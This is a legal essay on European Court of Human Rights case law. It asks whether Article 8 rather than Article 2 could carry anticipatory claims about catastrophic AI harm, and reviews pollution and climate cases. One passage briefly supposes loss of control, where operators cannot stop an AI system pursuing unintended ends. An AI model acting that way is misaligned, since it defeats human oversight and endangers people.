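# Article 8 of the European Convention as an alternative to the right to life for claims about future catastrophic AI harm

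## The two rights and the path of a claim about future harm

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, four women over the age of 80 and a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and that heatwaves were harming their health. On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. The vote was sixteen to one, according to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The Court ruled only for the association and declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible, because none of them had shown that the heat affected her severely enough. The applicants had also relied on Article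 2, the right to life, but the Grand Chamber examined the association's complaint under Article 8 alone, according to the Court's judgment, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024).

So a state can breach the right to private life by failing to guard against harm that lies partly in the future. A complaint about advanced artificial intelligence might take the same route. The right to life is the obvious right to invoke against a technology that might kill many people, but a claim must meet a demanding condition to fall under it, and the condition for Article 8 looks milder.

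### The two articles

European governments signed the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* in Rome on 4 November 1950. The Court, which sits in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the Convention, but it does not hear cases against companies. A judgment binds only the state in the case, though Balkan Green Energy News reported the Swiss ruling as a precedent for all 46 members of the Council of Europe.

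Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The rest concerns killing by the state. Officials may not kill intentionally, though the text still allows executions after a court sentence. They may use force that causes death only where it is absolutely necessary, for instance to defend someone from violence or to make an arrest.

The first paragraph of Article 8 requires the state to respect every person's "private and family life, his home and his correspondence". The second allows a public authority to interfere only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, or the protection of other people's rights. Article 2 has no comparable list. A Council of Europe leaflet accordingly classes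 the right to life as absolute and the right to private life as one that states may restrict.

The two rights also differ under Article 15, which covers war and other emergencies that threaten the life of the nation. A government may then suspend Article 8 as far as the situation strictly requires, but it may suspend Article 2 only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

As worded, both articles mostly restrain officials. A complaint about AI would instead allege that a private company built something dangerous and the state failed to intervene. The doctrine of positive obligations makes such a complaint possible. A positive obligation is a duty on the state to act to protect a right, including against private parties. The doctrine has some basis in Article 1, under which states undertake to "secure" the Convention rights to everyone within their jurisdiction.

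### How private life came to cover health

Article 8 mentions health only as a reason for limiting the right. The Convention also has no article protecting the environment as such, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to environmental case-law (2025). The judges extended the right to respect for private life to cover pollution in a case about a waste-treatment plant.

*Case of López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a plant owned by a company with several tanneries in the town of Lorca. The plant was built with the help of a state subsidy on municipal land, twelve metres from Gregoria López Ostra's home. It started up in July 1988 without a licence, malfunctioned, and filled the district with fumes and smells. The town council rehoused the residents for three months and stopped part of the plant's work. The López Ostra family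 then went home and lived with the remaining nuisance for more than three years, until the daughter's paediatrician advised moving her away.

A regional court in Spain accepted that the plant spoiled the neighbours' quality of life, but it saw no serious risk to their health and thought the loss of quality of life was not enough to infringe a fundamental right. The judges in Strasbourg took a broader view. They held that severe pollution can harm people's well-being and stop them enjoying their homes, and so damage private and family life, even where it does not seriously endanger their health. They held Spain responsible even though the company had produced the fumes, because the town had allowed the plant on its land, the state had subsidised it, and the authorities had then resisted court orders to close it. The judges weighed Lorca's need for somewhere to treat its waste against the family's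 interests and found that Spain had not struck a fair balance.

*Lopez Ostra v Spain* was the first case in which the Court found that a state had breached Article 8 by failing to control industrial pollution, according to the entry of that name in InforMEA's database of environmental law. The Council of Europe (2005) survey of the case-law lists only one earlier judgment, *Powell and Rayner v. the United Kingdom* (1990), alongside it under the heading of pollution as an interference with Convention rights.

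The positive obligation has since become fairly definite. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights summarised it as a duty to have laws suited to the dangerous activity and its level of risk, covering such things as licensing, operation and supervision, and to enforce them in practice and in good time. The Court added that the principles under Articles 2 and 8 are very largely the same.

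### The stages of a complaint

A complaint can fail at any of six stages. The Grand Chamber decided three climate cases on the same day in April 2024, with different outcomes, which the European Court of Human Rights summarises in *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*.

An applicant must first establish jurisdiction. A state owes the Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, normally those on its territory. The applicants in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* blamed 33 states for the effects of climate change on them. The Court rejected their complaints against every state but Portugal on jurisdiction, because it found no ground in the Convention for extending those states' jurisdiction to cover the applicants. By the same reasoning, a resident of Lyon who feared an AI system built on another continent would have to complain about what France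 had failed to do.

The same Duarte Agostinho applicants lost against Portugal at the second stage, the use of domestic remedies, because they had tried none there. Article 35 requires people to try the remedies in their own legal system first and then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. Meeting this requirement takes years. The Swiss women made their first request to the federal authorities in November 2016, lost before a government department and two courts, and applied to Strasbourg in November 2020. They received their judgment more than seven years after their first request. A complaint about AI could easily take longer to resolve than the models that prompted it remain in use. However, the European Court of Human Rights held in López Ostra that where a situation persists, it may consider facts that arise after the application.

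Next, the applicant must have victim status. Article 34 admits people, groups and non-governmental organisations that claim to be the victim of a violation, and the Court interprets this to mean that the violation must affect the applicant personally. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought in the general interest. A former mayor of Grande-Synthe lacked victim status in *Carême v. France*, as did the four Swiss women. The association could still proceed because the Court granted it association standing, which let it complain on behalf of people whose rights were at stake.

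The choice between the two articles comes up only after that. An article is applicable if the facts fall within its scope, which is a separate question from whether the state breached it and comes first. Where a dangerous activity has killed no one in the case, Article 2 applies if there is a real and imminent risk to life. Article 8 applies only if there is an actual interference with the applicant's own private life or home and the interference reaches a minimum severity. In practice, the Court does not always follow this order. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it decided victim status and applicability together.

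If an article applies, the judges decide whether the state has breached it. A state has a margin of appreciation, meaning latitude in choosing how to meet its obligations. The Court checks whether the state has exceeded that margin and does not design the policy itself. Switzerland had exceeded its margin, in part because it had never quantified its national emissions limits and had missed its earlier targets.

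The final stage is the remedy, which can include money awarded by the Court under Article 41. López Ostra claimed about 25 million pesetas in damages and received 4 million. The Swiss association claimed no damages and received 80,000 euros towards its costs. Apart from any award of money, a judgment is essentially a declaration. The state must choose measures to end the violation, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises what the state does.

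The Swiss case gives some idea of what that supervision involves. The European Court of Human Rights declined to prescribe particular measures. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) records that the Committee's deputies examined Switzerland's progress for the second time in September 2025. According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025), a party to the dispute, the Committee did not insist further on a carbon budget and invited Switzerland to set up a national body to monitor the country's progress. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, an entry last checked in April 2026, lists compliance as "in progress".

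### Complaining before the harm

These stages suit a person who has already suffered harm better than they suit an anticipatory claim, which is a complaint about harm that has not yet happened to the applicant. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights restated its usual position that in theory it can examine a violation only after it has occurred, and that it rarely makes exceptions.

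A claim about future harm is hard to prove partly because it rests on forecasts, whereas López Ostra could put forward gas measurements, medical certificates and the statements of police officers whom the smell had nauseated. A personal link is also hard to show. A danger to a whole population does not single anyone out, and a complaint about it starts to resemble the *actio popularis* that the Convention excludes. The judges in KlimaSeniorinnen also worried about the separation of powers, because if nearly everybody counts as a victim, litigation becomes a way of changing general policy without going through parliament.

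A government can nearly always argue that there is still time to prevent the harm. The Swiss courts reasoned this way about global warming, but the Grand Chamber was not persuaded because those courts had not properly examined the science.

However, waiting for harm to happen is a problem when the harm is irreversible. Four million pesetas compensated for three years of fumes, though perhaps poorly, but a judgment that arrives after an irreversible disaster is worth very little to anybody. The Grand Chamber gave the risk of irreversible harm as one of its reasons for letting associations sue, and it warned that defining victims too narrowly could prevent it from reviewing even obvious failures of government. But the climate case was not purely about future harm, because the judges had evidence that climate change was already making people ill and killing some of them.

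The one dissenter on Article 8, Judge Tim Eicke, accepted everything his colleagues had written about the danger but objected to the role they had given the Court. In his view, they had created a right with no basis in Article 8 and had expanded victim status unnecessarily. An applicant worried about AI can expect to face the same objection, and more or better evidence would not answer it.

### The argument for using Article 8

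Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause deaths or disruption on a very large scale. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a capable system to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. It could also happen through loss of control, where operators cannot stop a system from pursuing ends they did not intend. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so a complaint about one would be anticipatory.

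The case for bringing such a complaint under Article 8 can be put as follows:

1. Where a dangerous activity has killed no one in the case, Article 2 applies only if there is a real and imminent risk to life.
2. Article 8 applies on less.
3. Catastrophic AI risk fails the Article 2 test and passes the Article 8 test.
4. Once Article 8 applies, it gives protection worth having.

If all four premises hold, Article 8 is a real alternative to the right to life for people who want a state to act before a disaster. But "less" in the second premise could mean a less serious kind of harm, an easier test for who may complain, or a weaker duty on the state once the article applies. López Ostra supports the first reading. It doesn't support the second, because the applicant lived twelve metres from the plant, and the Swiss women, whose complaint was also about health and well-being, still failed on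 victim status. A weaker duty would count against the fourth premise.

Even the first reading gives an AI applicant only limited help. The applicant in López Ostra could succeed without a threat to her life because Article 8 covers harms milder than death. Catastrophic AI harm is not milder, so if a claim about it fails the Article 2 test, that will be because the harm is too uncertain or too far off. López Ostra did not raise that problem, since the fumes in Lorca had already reached the applicant's home. The third premise therefore also requires Article 8 to cover harm that is less certain or further off than Article 2 allows, which the case does not establish.

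An applicant who chooses Article 8 because she expects an Article 2 claim to fail loses nothing if the judges do accept that advanced AI poses a real and imminent risk to life, since she could then rely on both articles. But Article 8 would do her little or no good if it does not cover a danger of this kind, or if she wins only a declaration that her government can satisfy by setting up a monitoring body.

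## What counts as a real and imminent risk to life

An applicant needs Article 8 for a complaint about AI only if Article 2 does not cover it, and that depends on how much Article 2 requires of someone who is alive and unhurt. The Grand Chamber set out the test in a case about a car crash.

In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights clarified when Article 2 covers someone who survived and does not claim that anyone meant to kill him. Tănase was left seriously disabled in 2004 when a moving vehicle pushed his car into a parked one. Prosecutors investigated him and the two other drivers but dropped the case in 2012, and he complained to the Court about how they had handled it.

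In Tănase, the European Court of Human Rights considers whether an activity, public or private, by its very nature put the person's life at real and imminent risk, and whether the person suffered injuries that appeared life-threatening at the time. The judgment joins the two factors with "and", which suggests that an applicant must show both. But the lines that follow, which the Court quoted in KlimaSeniorinnen, allow a complaint without injuries if the activity is dangerous and puts life at real and imminent risk. A summary of Tănase by the Court's lawyers, which does not bind the judges, uses "or".

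In practice, how serious the injuries are matters more when the danger of the activity is less evident. The judges did not settle whether driving is particularly dangerous, because Tănase's injuries were serious enough to bring his complaint under Article 2 either way. He lost on the merits by thirteen votes to four.

An applicant with an anticipatory claim has no injuries to rely on, so her case depends entirely on how dangerous the activity is. According to the same summary, injuries matter more where detailed rules govern a risky private activity and nobody disputes that the rules are adequate. A government would therefore want to show that it had regulated the activity, and the applicant would reply that her complaint is that the regulation is inadequate.

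One part of Tănase helps people who complain early. If it is unclear during an event whether someone's life is in danger, it is enough that the risk appears real and imminent at that moment. However, the ruling concerned the duty to investigate an accident that had already happened. Opening an inquiry because a life seemed to be at risk burdens a state much less than restricting an industry for the same reason.

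The crash also fell outside Article 8, because Tănase had chosen to drive, he was doing so in public, traffic rules kept the risk down, and no one had intended to hurt him. Strasbourg Observers (2019) noted that the Court had used the criterion of intent before. Article 8 therefore doesn't always have a lower threshold than Article 2, since Tănase's complaint came under the right to life but not under the right to private life. The threshold may still be lower for dangers that reach people in their homes, as the fumes in Lorca did.

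### "Real" and "imminent"

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Grand Chamber applied the Tănase test to climate change. It accepted that climate change can by its very nature put a person's life at risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had found with medium confidence that human-caused warming increases deaths from heat. Other studies attributed tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. But evidence of deaths across a population was not enough, because Article 2 does not protect everybody in the abstract from every kind of environmental harm. There must be a real and imminent risk to life in the particular case.

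The European Court of Human Rights then defined a "real" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and an "imminent" one as a threat that is close both physically and in time. "Ascertainable" concerns the evidence, so even a very grave danger could fail the test if the evidence for it is too weak. The judges added that a general rule may be impossible because so much depends on the circumstances.

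All of this concerns whether Article 2 applies, not whether a state has breached it. Under the Osman test, named after a 1998 case against the United Kingdom, a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to life and failed to act.

Climate change does not fit this definition of imminence well. Much of the harm lies decades ahead, and by the time it is close, it may be too late to prevent. The Grand Chamber therefore said that judges must read the test in light of the grave risk that the effects will become inevitable and irreversible. As adapted, the test requires the threat to have some "material and temporal proximity" to the harm the applicant complains of.

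The judges did not explain the effect of this small change in wording. Under the ordinary definition, imminence depends on how near the threat is, and the cases behind that definition concern how near it came to the applicant. Under the adapted definition, it depends on how near the threat is to the harm. On one plausible reading, a danger already at work can count as imminent even if the deaths come later, as long as it leads to them fairly directly.

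The Grand Chamber's remark about life expectancy supports that reading. The judges said that if an applicant has established victim status, "a serious risk of a significant decline in a person's life expectancy" ought also to make Article 2 applicable. On this approach, Article 2 can apply to someone whose expected lifespan falls from 88 to 84 because of repeated heatwaves, even though she cannot say which heatwave will kill her or when.

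The remark carries limited weight, though, because the Grand Chamber stated the principle about life expectancy without applying it to anyone. The principle helps only people who already have victim status, which the four Swiss women lacked. For the association, the judges called it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failures had consequences grave enough for Article 2, and they left the matter undecided.

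### The Vladivostok flood

*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) shows what physical closeness means when danger is sudden. On 7 August 2001, exceptionally heavy rain fell on Vladivostok. A state-owned company released a large amount of water from the Pionerskoye reservoir because the dam might otherwise have broken, and the water flooded the area along the river below. The residents who complained said the authorities had known for two years that the river channel was in a poor state. The government admitted that the reservoir had no working system to warn people of a sudden release.

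The six applicants had suffered no injuries and lost no relatives. Russia argued that Article 2 therefore did not apply to them, and contrasted their case with *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, in which a mudslide in the town of Tyrnauz killed eight people, according to InforMEA.

The European Court of Human Rights grouped the applicants by where they had been that afternoon. Three were at home, where the water rose quickly to 1.2 metres in two of their flats and 1.5 metres in the other. One was a disabled 63-year-old, another could not swim, and the third had to carry her 21-month-old child through breast-deep water full of debris. The judges had no doubt that all three had faced an imminent risk to their lives, and they held that the absence of injuries made no difference.

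The other three applicants had been out and came home in the evening, after the water had drained from their flats. The judges saw no evidence that the flood had ever threatened their lives, so they held that Article 2 did not apply and rejected this part of the complaint. For the applicants who had been at home, the Court treated the operation of the reservoir as a dangerous industrial activity and found a breach of Article 2. It also found breaches of Article 8 and of the right to property, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012).

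The Court's treatment of the absent residents is awkward for anyone bringing an anticipatory claim. These three applicants lived below the same reservoir and beside the same neglected river as their neighbours. According to Nearly Legal (2012), the authorities remained inactive even after the flood, so the risk to residents appeared to persist when the Court gave judgment more than ten years later. Yet living there did not bring the three within Article 2. This was partly because the complaint concerned the events of 7 August and not the years before or after. But the judges also plainly looked at whether each applicant had been caught in the flood, and did not count the risk of a future one.

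The European Court of Human Rights later asked for the same kind of evidence in *Larisa Viktorovna Serdyukova against Russia and Tamara Robertovna Medvedeva against Russia* (2021), which concerned floods in Pyatigorsk and Krymsk. It asked whether Article 2 applied and, in particular, how high the water had been around the applicants' homes.

### The Land of Fires

No such measurement was available in the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, a part of the Campania region around Naples and Caserta where criminal groups, businesses and private individuals dumped, buried and burned waste for decades, much of it hazardous. Between 2013 and 2015 the government listed ninety municipalities as affected. About 2.9 million people live in them, roughly half the region's population.

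According to a parliamentary commission's 1996 report, the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and a local health authority had found that cancer death rates had doubled in its thirty-five municipalities. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal organisations described to a second commission how hazardous waste was systematically buried, and the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. Prosecutors at one court seized a thousand contaminated sites between 1994 and 1998. Studies published in 2004 found raised cancer mortality in areas with illegal dumps, but did not establish that the waste had caused it.

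Italy did not appear to dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life and health. It argued that nobody had proved scientifically that the pollution had caused the illness of any particular applicant or of a relative who had died. This was a serious objection, because cancer has many causes and the waste came from many places. Earlier pollution cases had mostly involved a single identifiable source, such as the plant in Lorca.

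The judges accepted that the risk was real. Unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste was inherently dangerous, and the authorities had long known about it and had received repeated reports of rising cancer rates. The early studies did not prove a direct link, but they raised credible concerns about life-threatening effects, and the researchers called for more research as a priority. The judges also noted that in 2011 the United States Navy issued precautionary measures for its personnel living in the area, despite having little information from the Italian authorities.

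They then counted the lack of proof against Italy. They said that one of a state's most important duties under Article 2 is to investigate a danger and assess how serious it is. If missing proof about individual applicants removed the duty to protect them, a state could avoid that duty by not investigating. So where the authorities have known about the general risk for a long time, uncertainty about its precise effects on a given person does not excuse them from acting.

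The judges described this reasoning as a precautionary approach, but they relaxed the standard of proof only on how a known danger had affected particular people. ClientEarth, an environmental organisation that intervened in the case, had argued that states must err on the side of caution even when it is uncertain whether a risk exists. The judges did not go that far, and they did not say that Article 2 applies where experts disagree about whether there is a danger to life.

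The judges relied on different facts to find that the risk was imminent. The applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the state had listed. The pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" for decades, and it was continuing when they applied to Strasbourg. The judges did not estimate when anyone might fall ill. They did not require a proven link between a particular pollutant and a fatal disease, and they expressly contrasted this with Brincat, an earlier case about exposure to a dangerous substance.

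As a result, applicants had to prove where they had lived, but did not have to prove a diagnosis. Judge Frédéric Krenc, who agreed with the outcome, noted this in a separate opinion. Some applicants still failed because they could not show that they or their relatives had lived in an affected area, and the Court refused to hear the associations. The reliance on official lists would also have made the case harder for someone in an unlisted town, even though a Senate committee had said that Italy based its list on presumptions and that unlisted places were not necessarily clean. The argument that a state cannot benefit from its own failure to investigate might have helped her.

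Once Article 2 applied, Italy had to show that it had done everything that could reasonably have been required of it. The Court gave the authorities wide latitude in choosing measures but expected them to respond promptly and systematically. Nearly everything the government relied on dated from after 2013. The main decree of that year covered only agricultural land, and testing had not begun on some plots eight years later. A regulation on contaminated farmland that was due within ninety days of a 2014 law took until 2019. The government could point to only seven sets of criminal proceedings, and some charges had become time-barred. The Court found a breach of Article 2 and saw no need to decide on Article 8.

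Cannavacciuolo carries less authority than KlimaSeniorinnen because a Chamber of seven judges decided it and tied their reasoning to the specific circumstances. But both judges who wrote separate opinions supported the finding against Italy under Article 2. Judge Eicke, the only judge to dissent on Article 8 in KlimaSeniorinnen, also sat on the Cannavacciuolo panel and did not write a separate opinion.

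### Harm soon or exposure now

According to the Court, an imminent risk must be close in time, but it is not obvious whether the death itself must be close or just the applicant's exposure to the danger, even if death would follow years later.

The natural meaning of "imminent" supports requiring the harm to be close in time. So does Kolyadenko, where people who might have drowned within minutes succeeded but those who might drown in some later flood did not. The requirement makes sense because almost any failure of government might eventually lead to someone's death, and without it Article 2 would apply to most public policy. This reading also explains why the Grand Chamber doubted that Article 2 applied to the Swiss association's complaint.

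Cannavacciuolo is a problem for this view. The judges relied on where people lived, how long the pollution had lasted and the fact that nobody could avoid it, all of which concern exposure. Defenders of the view could reply that people who have lived among toxic waste for twenty years may develop a fatal illness at any time, so harm is always close for some of them. That may be true, but the judges did not give that reason.

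The better reading, then, is that present exposure to the risk is enough. The wording of the test allows this, because the risk, not the death, must be imminent. This reading fits the adapted test in KlimaSeniorinnen and the remark about life expectancy. It can also explain Kolyadenko, since the residents who had gone out were never in the water.

But this reading covers less than an applicant might hope. In Cannavacciuolo, the pollution had been going on for decades, and poisons were already in Campania's soil, water and air. In Kolyadenko and Budayeva, the disaster had happened before anyone complained to Strasbourg. None of these judgments applied Article 2 to a disaster that had not begun. A person who lives below a badly maintained dam on a dry day is exposed only to a possible disaster. If the harm must come soon, she needs evidence that the dam is about to fail. If exposure is enough,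 she needs to persuade the judges that living with a possible disaster counts as exposure, which the Court's treatment of the absent residents in Vladivostok makes difficult.

The remark about life expectancy may be her best argument. Suppose she is 40 and could otherwise expect to live another 42 years, and there is a 5% chance that the dam will burst and kill her ten years from now. That risk reduces her life expectancy by 5% of the 32 years she would have had left, or about a year and a half. A slow poison could reduce it by the same amount, and it is hard to see why only the poison should count.

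Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the dam than the poisoned soil, at least where the feared harm is a sudden disaster. An applicant making this argument about AI would still need victim status and would have to show that her figure, whether 5% or another, was sufficiently ascertainable. An engineer can inspect a dam to support such a figure, but it is much less clear what would support one for an AI catastrophe.

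## How and why the Court leaves Article 2 aside

In many pollution cases, the applicants rely on both Article 2 and Article 8, and the Court rules under Article 8 without deciding whether there was a real and imminent risk to life. These rulings therefore do not show that all the applicants failed the Article 2 test, and they give only limited support to the premise that Article 8 can apply without such a risk.

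When the Court leaves Article 2 aside, it sometimes does so because the danger was too slight or too distant for the right to life to apply. More often it considers a separate ruling on Article 2 unnecessary because it can deal with the complaint under Article 8. In the Swiss climate case, it doubted whether Article 2 applied but did not decide. Only a finding that Article 2 does not apply shows that Article 8 covers something that Article 2 does not.

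### Dangers that fell short

The European Court of Human Rights made such a finding in its 2003 admissibility decision in *Fadeyeva v. Russia*. Nadezhda Fadeyeva lived in a council flat in the steel town of Cherepovets, inside the "sanitary security zone" around the Severstal steelworks. Pollution in this thousand-metre-wide strip could exceed the legal limits, and Russian law allowed no housing there. Between 1990 and 1999, average dust levels in the zone were 1.6 to 1.9 times the limit, and formaldehyde levels were 2 to 4.7 times the limit. A Russian court accepted in 1996 that the authorities should have moved her. They eventually put her at number 6,820 on the general housing waiting list, where, according to Fadeyeva, the first person had been waiting since 1968.

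She complained that the steelworks endangered her life and health. The judges unanimously rejected her Article 2 complaint as manifestly ill-founded. They held that she had not faced a "real and immediate risk" to her life or physical integrity and that her complaint belonged more appropriately under Article 8, where they admitted it for a full examination. Russia had conceded that Article 8 obliged it to resettle her, and argued only that the waiting list was a lawful way to do so.

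This only weakly supports the premise that Article 8 has a lower threshold than Article 2. The judges dealt with Article 2 in two sentences and did not discuss the pollution figures. They took the phrase "real and immediate risk" from *Osman*, which concerns whether a state has breached Article 2, and used it to decide whether the case raised an Article 2 issue at all. They also ruled before the Grand Chamber's 2004 judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, which the Court now cites for the principle that the duty to protect life extends to hazardous industry. Finally, the pollution around Fadeyeva's home had been present for years, so her case offers little guidance on a disaster that has not begun.

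The European Court of Human Rights' *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) is more instructive, because the Court applied both articles to claims from the same workforce. The men had repaired ships at a public yard in Malta and breathed asbestos there from the 1950s to the early 2000s. One of them, Mr Attard, died in 2006 at 61 from mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The Court found a breach of Article 2 for his relatives, as legalblog.ie's *Vital Health [ECHR]* records, and a breach of Article 8 for the workers still alive. Sychenko's *Occupational Health in the Jurisprudence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014) also ties the Article 2 finding to the fact that exposure had killed a worker.

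Most of the living applicants had pleural plaques, which are thickened patches on the lining of the lungs, and were prone to the same cancer. Another, Mr Dyer, had no illness yet but was at risk of one. All the men had worked with the same substance and blamed the authorities for the same failure to protect them, but they differed in how ill they had become.

In Brincat, then, the choice of article depends on the kind of harm, and Article 8 covers the milder kind. But the judges also applied Article 8 to Dyer, who might yet die of his exposure. That is hard to reconcile with Cannavacciuolo, where residents came within Article 2 without having to prove any illness. It may matter that the waste in Campania still surrounded the applicants, whereas the Maltese workers' exposure had ended. Yet mesothelioma can appear decades after a person inhales asbestos fibres, so Dyer was still in danger.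 Someone who fears an AI catastrophe is in a weaker position than Dyer, who had at least been exposed to asbestos.

### When a ruling under Article 8 is enough

*Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) concerned a chemical factory about a kilometre from the applicants' homes in Manfredonia. In 1976 a tower at the factory exploded and released several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic. Hospitals treated 150 people for acute arsenic poisoning. The applicants complained that the authorities had never told them what risks they ran or what to do in another accident. They were still waiting for this information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

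The Court unanimously found a breach of Article 8. The applicants had also relied on Article 2, pointing out that workers from the factory had died of cancer. The Court said in one sentence that it did not need to consider Article 2 because it had already found a breach of Article 8.

That sentence does not imply that the factory posed no real and imminent risk to life, and two judges thought Article 2 was relevant. Judge Walsh wrote that Italy had breached it. Judge Jambrek did not go so far, but he thought it might be time for the Court to develop the right to life to cover "situations of real and serious risk to life", and he cited the 150 poisonings as a reason to apply Article 2. The Court decided both Fadeyeva and Guerra under Article 8, but only Fadeyeva had lost her Article 2 claim.

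The Court still follows this practice. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), 153 people complained about a foundry in Salerno that had operated since 1960 and could process up to 300 tonnes of metal a day. In 2006 a municipal plan described the foundry as "absolutely incompatible" with its surroundings and set aside the area for housing on condition that the foundry moved. The authorities opened the area to housing although the foundry had not moved.

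Volunteers from two areas within three kilometres of the foundry had, on average, about five times as much mercury in their blood as the whole population studied. Another study found that people within a radius of four to six kilometres were more likely to die from several pollution-related diseases than people who were not exposed. The judges used six kilometres as a dividing line. They accepted that the pollution had made the 151 applicants inside it more vulnerable to illness and had affected their quality of life, which was enough for Article 8. They rejected the complaints of the two applicants who lived much further away because those two had not submitted enough evidence.

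The judges first restated that the right to life under Article 2 can apply to dangerous industrial activities. They noted that most environmental cases of a certain type had concerned one identified source of pollution and a fairly limited area, and that the Court had found it unnecessary to consider Article 2 separately in those cases. They saw no reason to do otherwise in Salerno, citing Guerra and two more recent Italian cases. They did not discuss whether the applicants' lives were at risk.

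In Guerra, the judges left Article 2 aside after the applicants had won under Article 8, but in L.F. they did so before deciding anything under Article 8. As a result, the two more distant applicants in L.F. lost under Article 8 without the judges ever examining their complaint about the right to life.

The Court decides which article a complaint falls under, whatever the applicant has argued, because it regards itself as "master of the characterisation" of the facts in law. In Guerra, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, had treated the lack of information as a matter of freedom of expression under Article 10. The Court held that Article 10 did not apply and turned to Article 8. Someone who complains about AI can likewise rely on Article 2, Article 8 or both, but the Court will decide which to apply.

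### Doubt without a decision

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Grand Chamber said that Article 8 "undoubtedly" applied to the association's complaint. It called it "more questionable" whether Article 2 did, and declined to analyse the threshold for Article 2 further.

The four women's individual complaints failed under both Article 2 and Article 8 because the women lacked victim status, so Article 8 gave them no advantage on standing. The Grand Chamber did not hold that there was no real and imminent risk to life, and nobody in the case lost because the threat to life was not serious enough.

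The judges had accepted that climate change kills people, but they doubted the consequences of Switzerland's own alleged failures. They did not explain this doubt, but one country's emissions are a small part of the total, and it is much easier to show that heat kills older women than to show that one government's inaction does. An applicant who feared an AI system would face a similar difficulty if it was being developed in another country and her own government could do little about it.

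A government facing a complaint about AI will quote the words "more questionable". They carry some weight because the Grand Chamber chose them, but they do not bind a later panel as a ruling on the threshold would. The applicant could fairly answer that the judges expressed a doubt about one country's climate policy and declined to resolve it.

The Court appears to have taken a similar approach in *Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), a complaint about Austria's refusal to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Climate Case Chart's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* reports that the judges restated the demanding condition for Article 2. The Court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025) explains that the individual applicants lost because they failed to show that climate change had affected them personally.

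### Reasons for the practice

The Court's main stated reason for leaving Article 2 aside is that it imposes much the same duties as Article 8. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights said it would take account of principles from both articles, and that together these helped to define an approach to climate change "under both provisions". In L.F., the Court based its account of Article 8 duties for dangerous activities on Öneryıldız, a right-to-life case, and kept the reference to citizens "whose lives might be endangered". Article 8 can therefore still apply when a danger is deadly, and the Grand Chamber expressly listed life among the things Article 8 protects from the effects of climate change.

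If a government has the same duties under both articles, examining the second would seldom change the outcome. But the two articles don't overlap completely. In L.F., the Court asked whether Italy had struck a fair balance between the residents' interests and those of society as a whole, the same test it had applied to Spain in López Ostra. A person whose life is in danger may reasonably object to having it weighed against a foundry's output.

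Judicial economy is another reason, and it explains Guerra well. The applicants had already won, and a ruling on Article 2 would have taken more work for little practical gain. This reason is less convincing for L.F., where the judges set Article 2 aside before they knew whether anyone would win. It also cannot explain why the judges so often start with Article 8, because they saved just as much work in Cannavacciuolo by starting with Article 2 and leaving Article 8 undecided.

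The judges may also want to avoid ruling on whether a danger threatens life. They have not given this as a reason, but the evidence in L.F. makes it plausible. Some applicants were ill and blamed the foundry, but their medical reports did not establish that the pollution had caused their illnesses. Under Article 8 the judges could instead ask whether the pollution had made the applicants more vulnerable to illness or had harmed their well-being. Article 2 would have required them to decide, on the same incomplete evidence, whether the pollution put the applicants' lives at real and imminent risk.

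In the climate case, it would have been awkward for the Grand Chamber to decide either way on whether Article 2 applied to the association's complaint. Applying it would have opened the right to life to claims on behalf of very large groups of people. If the Court had found Article 2 inapplicable, it would have had to reconcile that finding with its own account of people dying in heatwaves.

Leaving Article 2 aside can spare later applicants an unfavourable precedent. If the judges in L.F. had examined Article 2 and found the risk insufficient, later governments would have cited the ruling against people living near other polluting plants. But the practice also leaves very few rulings on what counts as a real and imminent risk when the danger is slow or far off. Applicants can't easily tell whether they have a good claim under Article 2, and judges who want to apply it more broadly have little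 precedent to build on.

### Judge Serghides's objection

Judge Georgios Serghides agreed that Italy had breached Article 8 in L.F., but he dissented in part because his colleagues had not examined Article 2. Their only reason, he noted, was that the pollution came from a single source and affected a limited area. He thought this irrelevant. He argued that the Court should not ignore a complaint under one article just because it arises from the same facts as a complaint under another.

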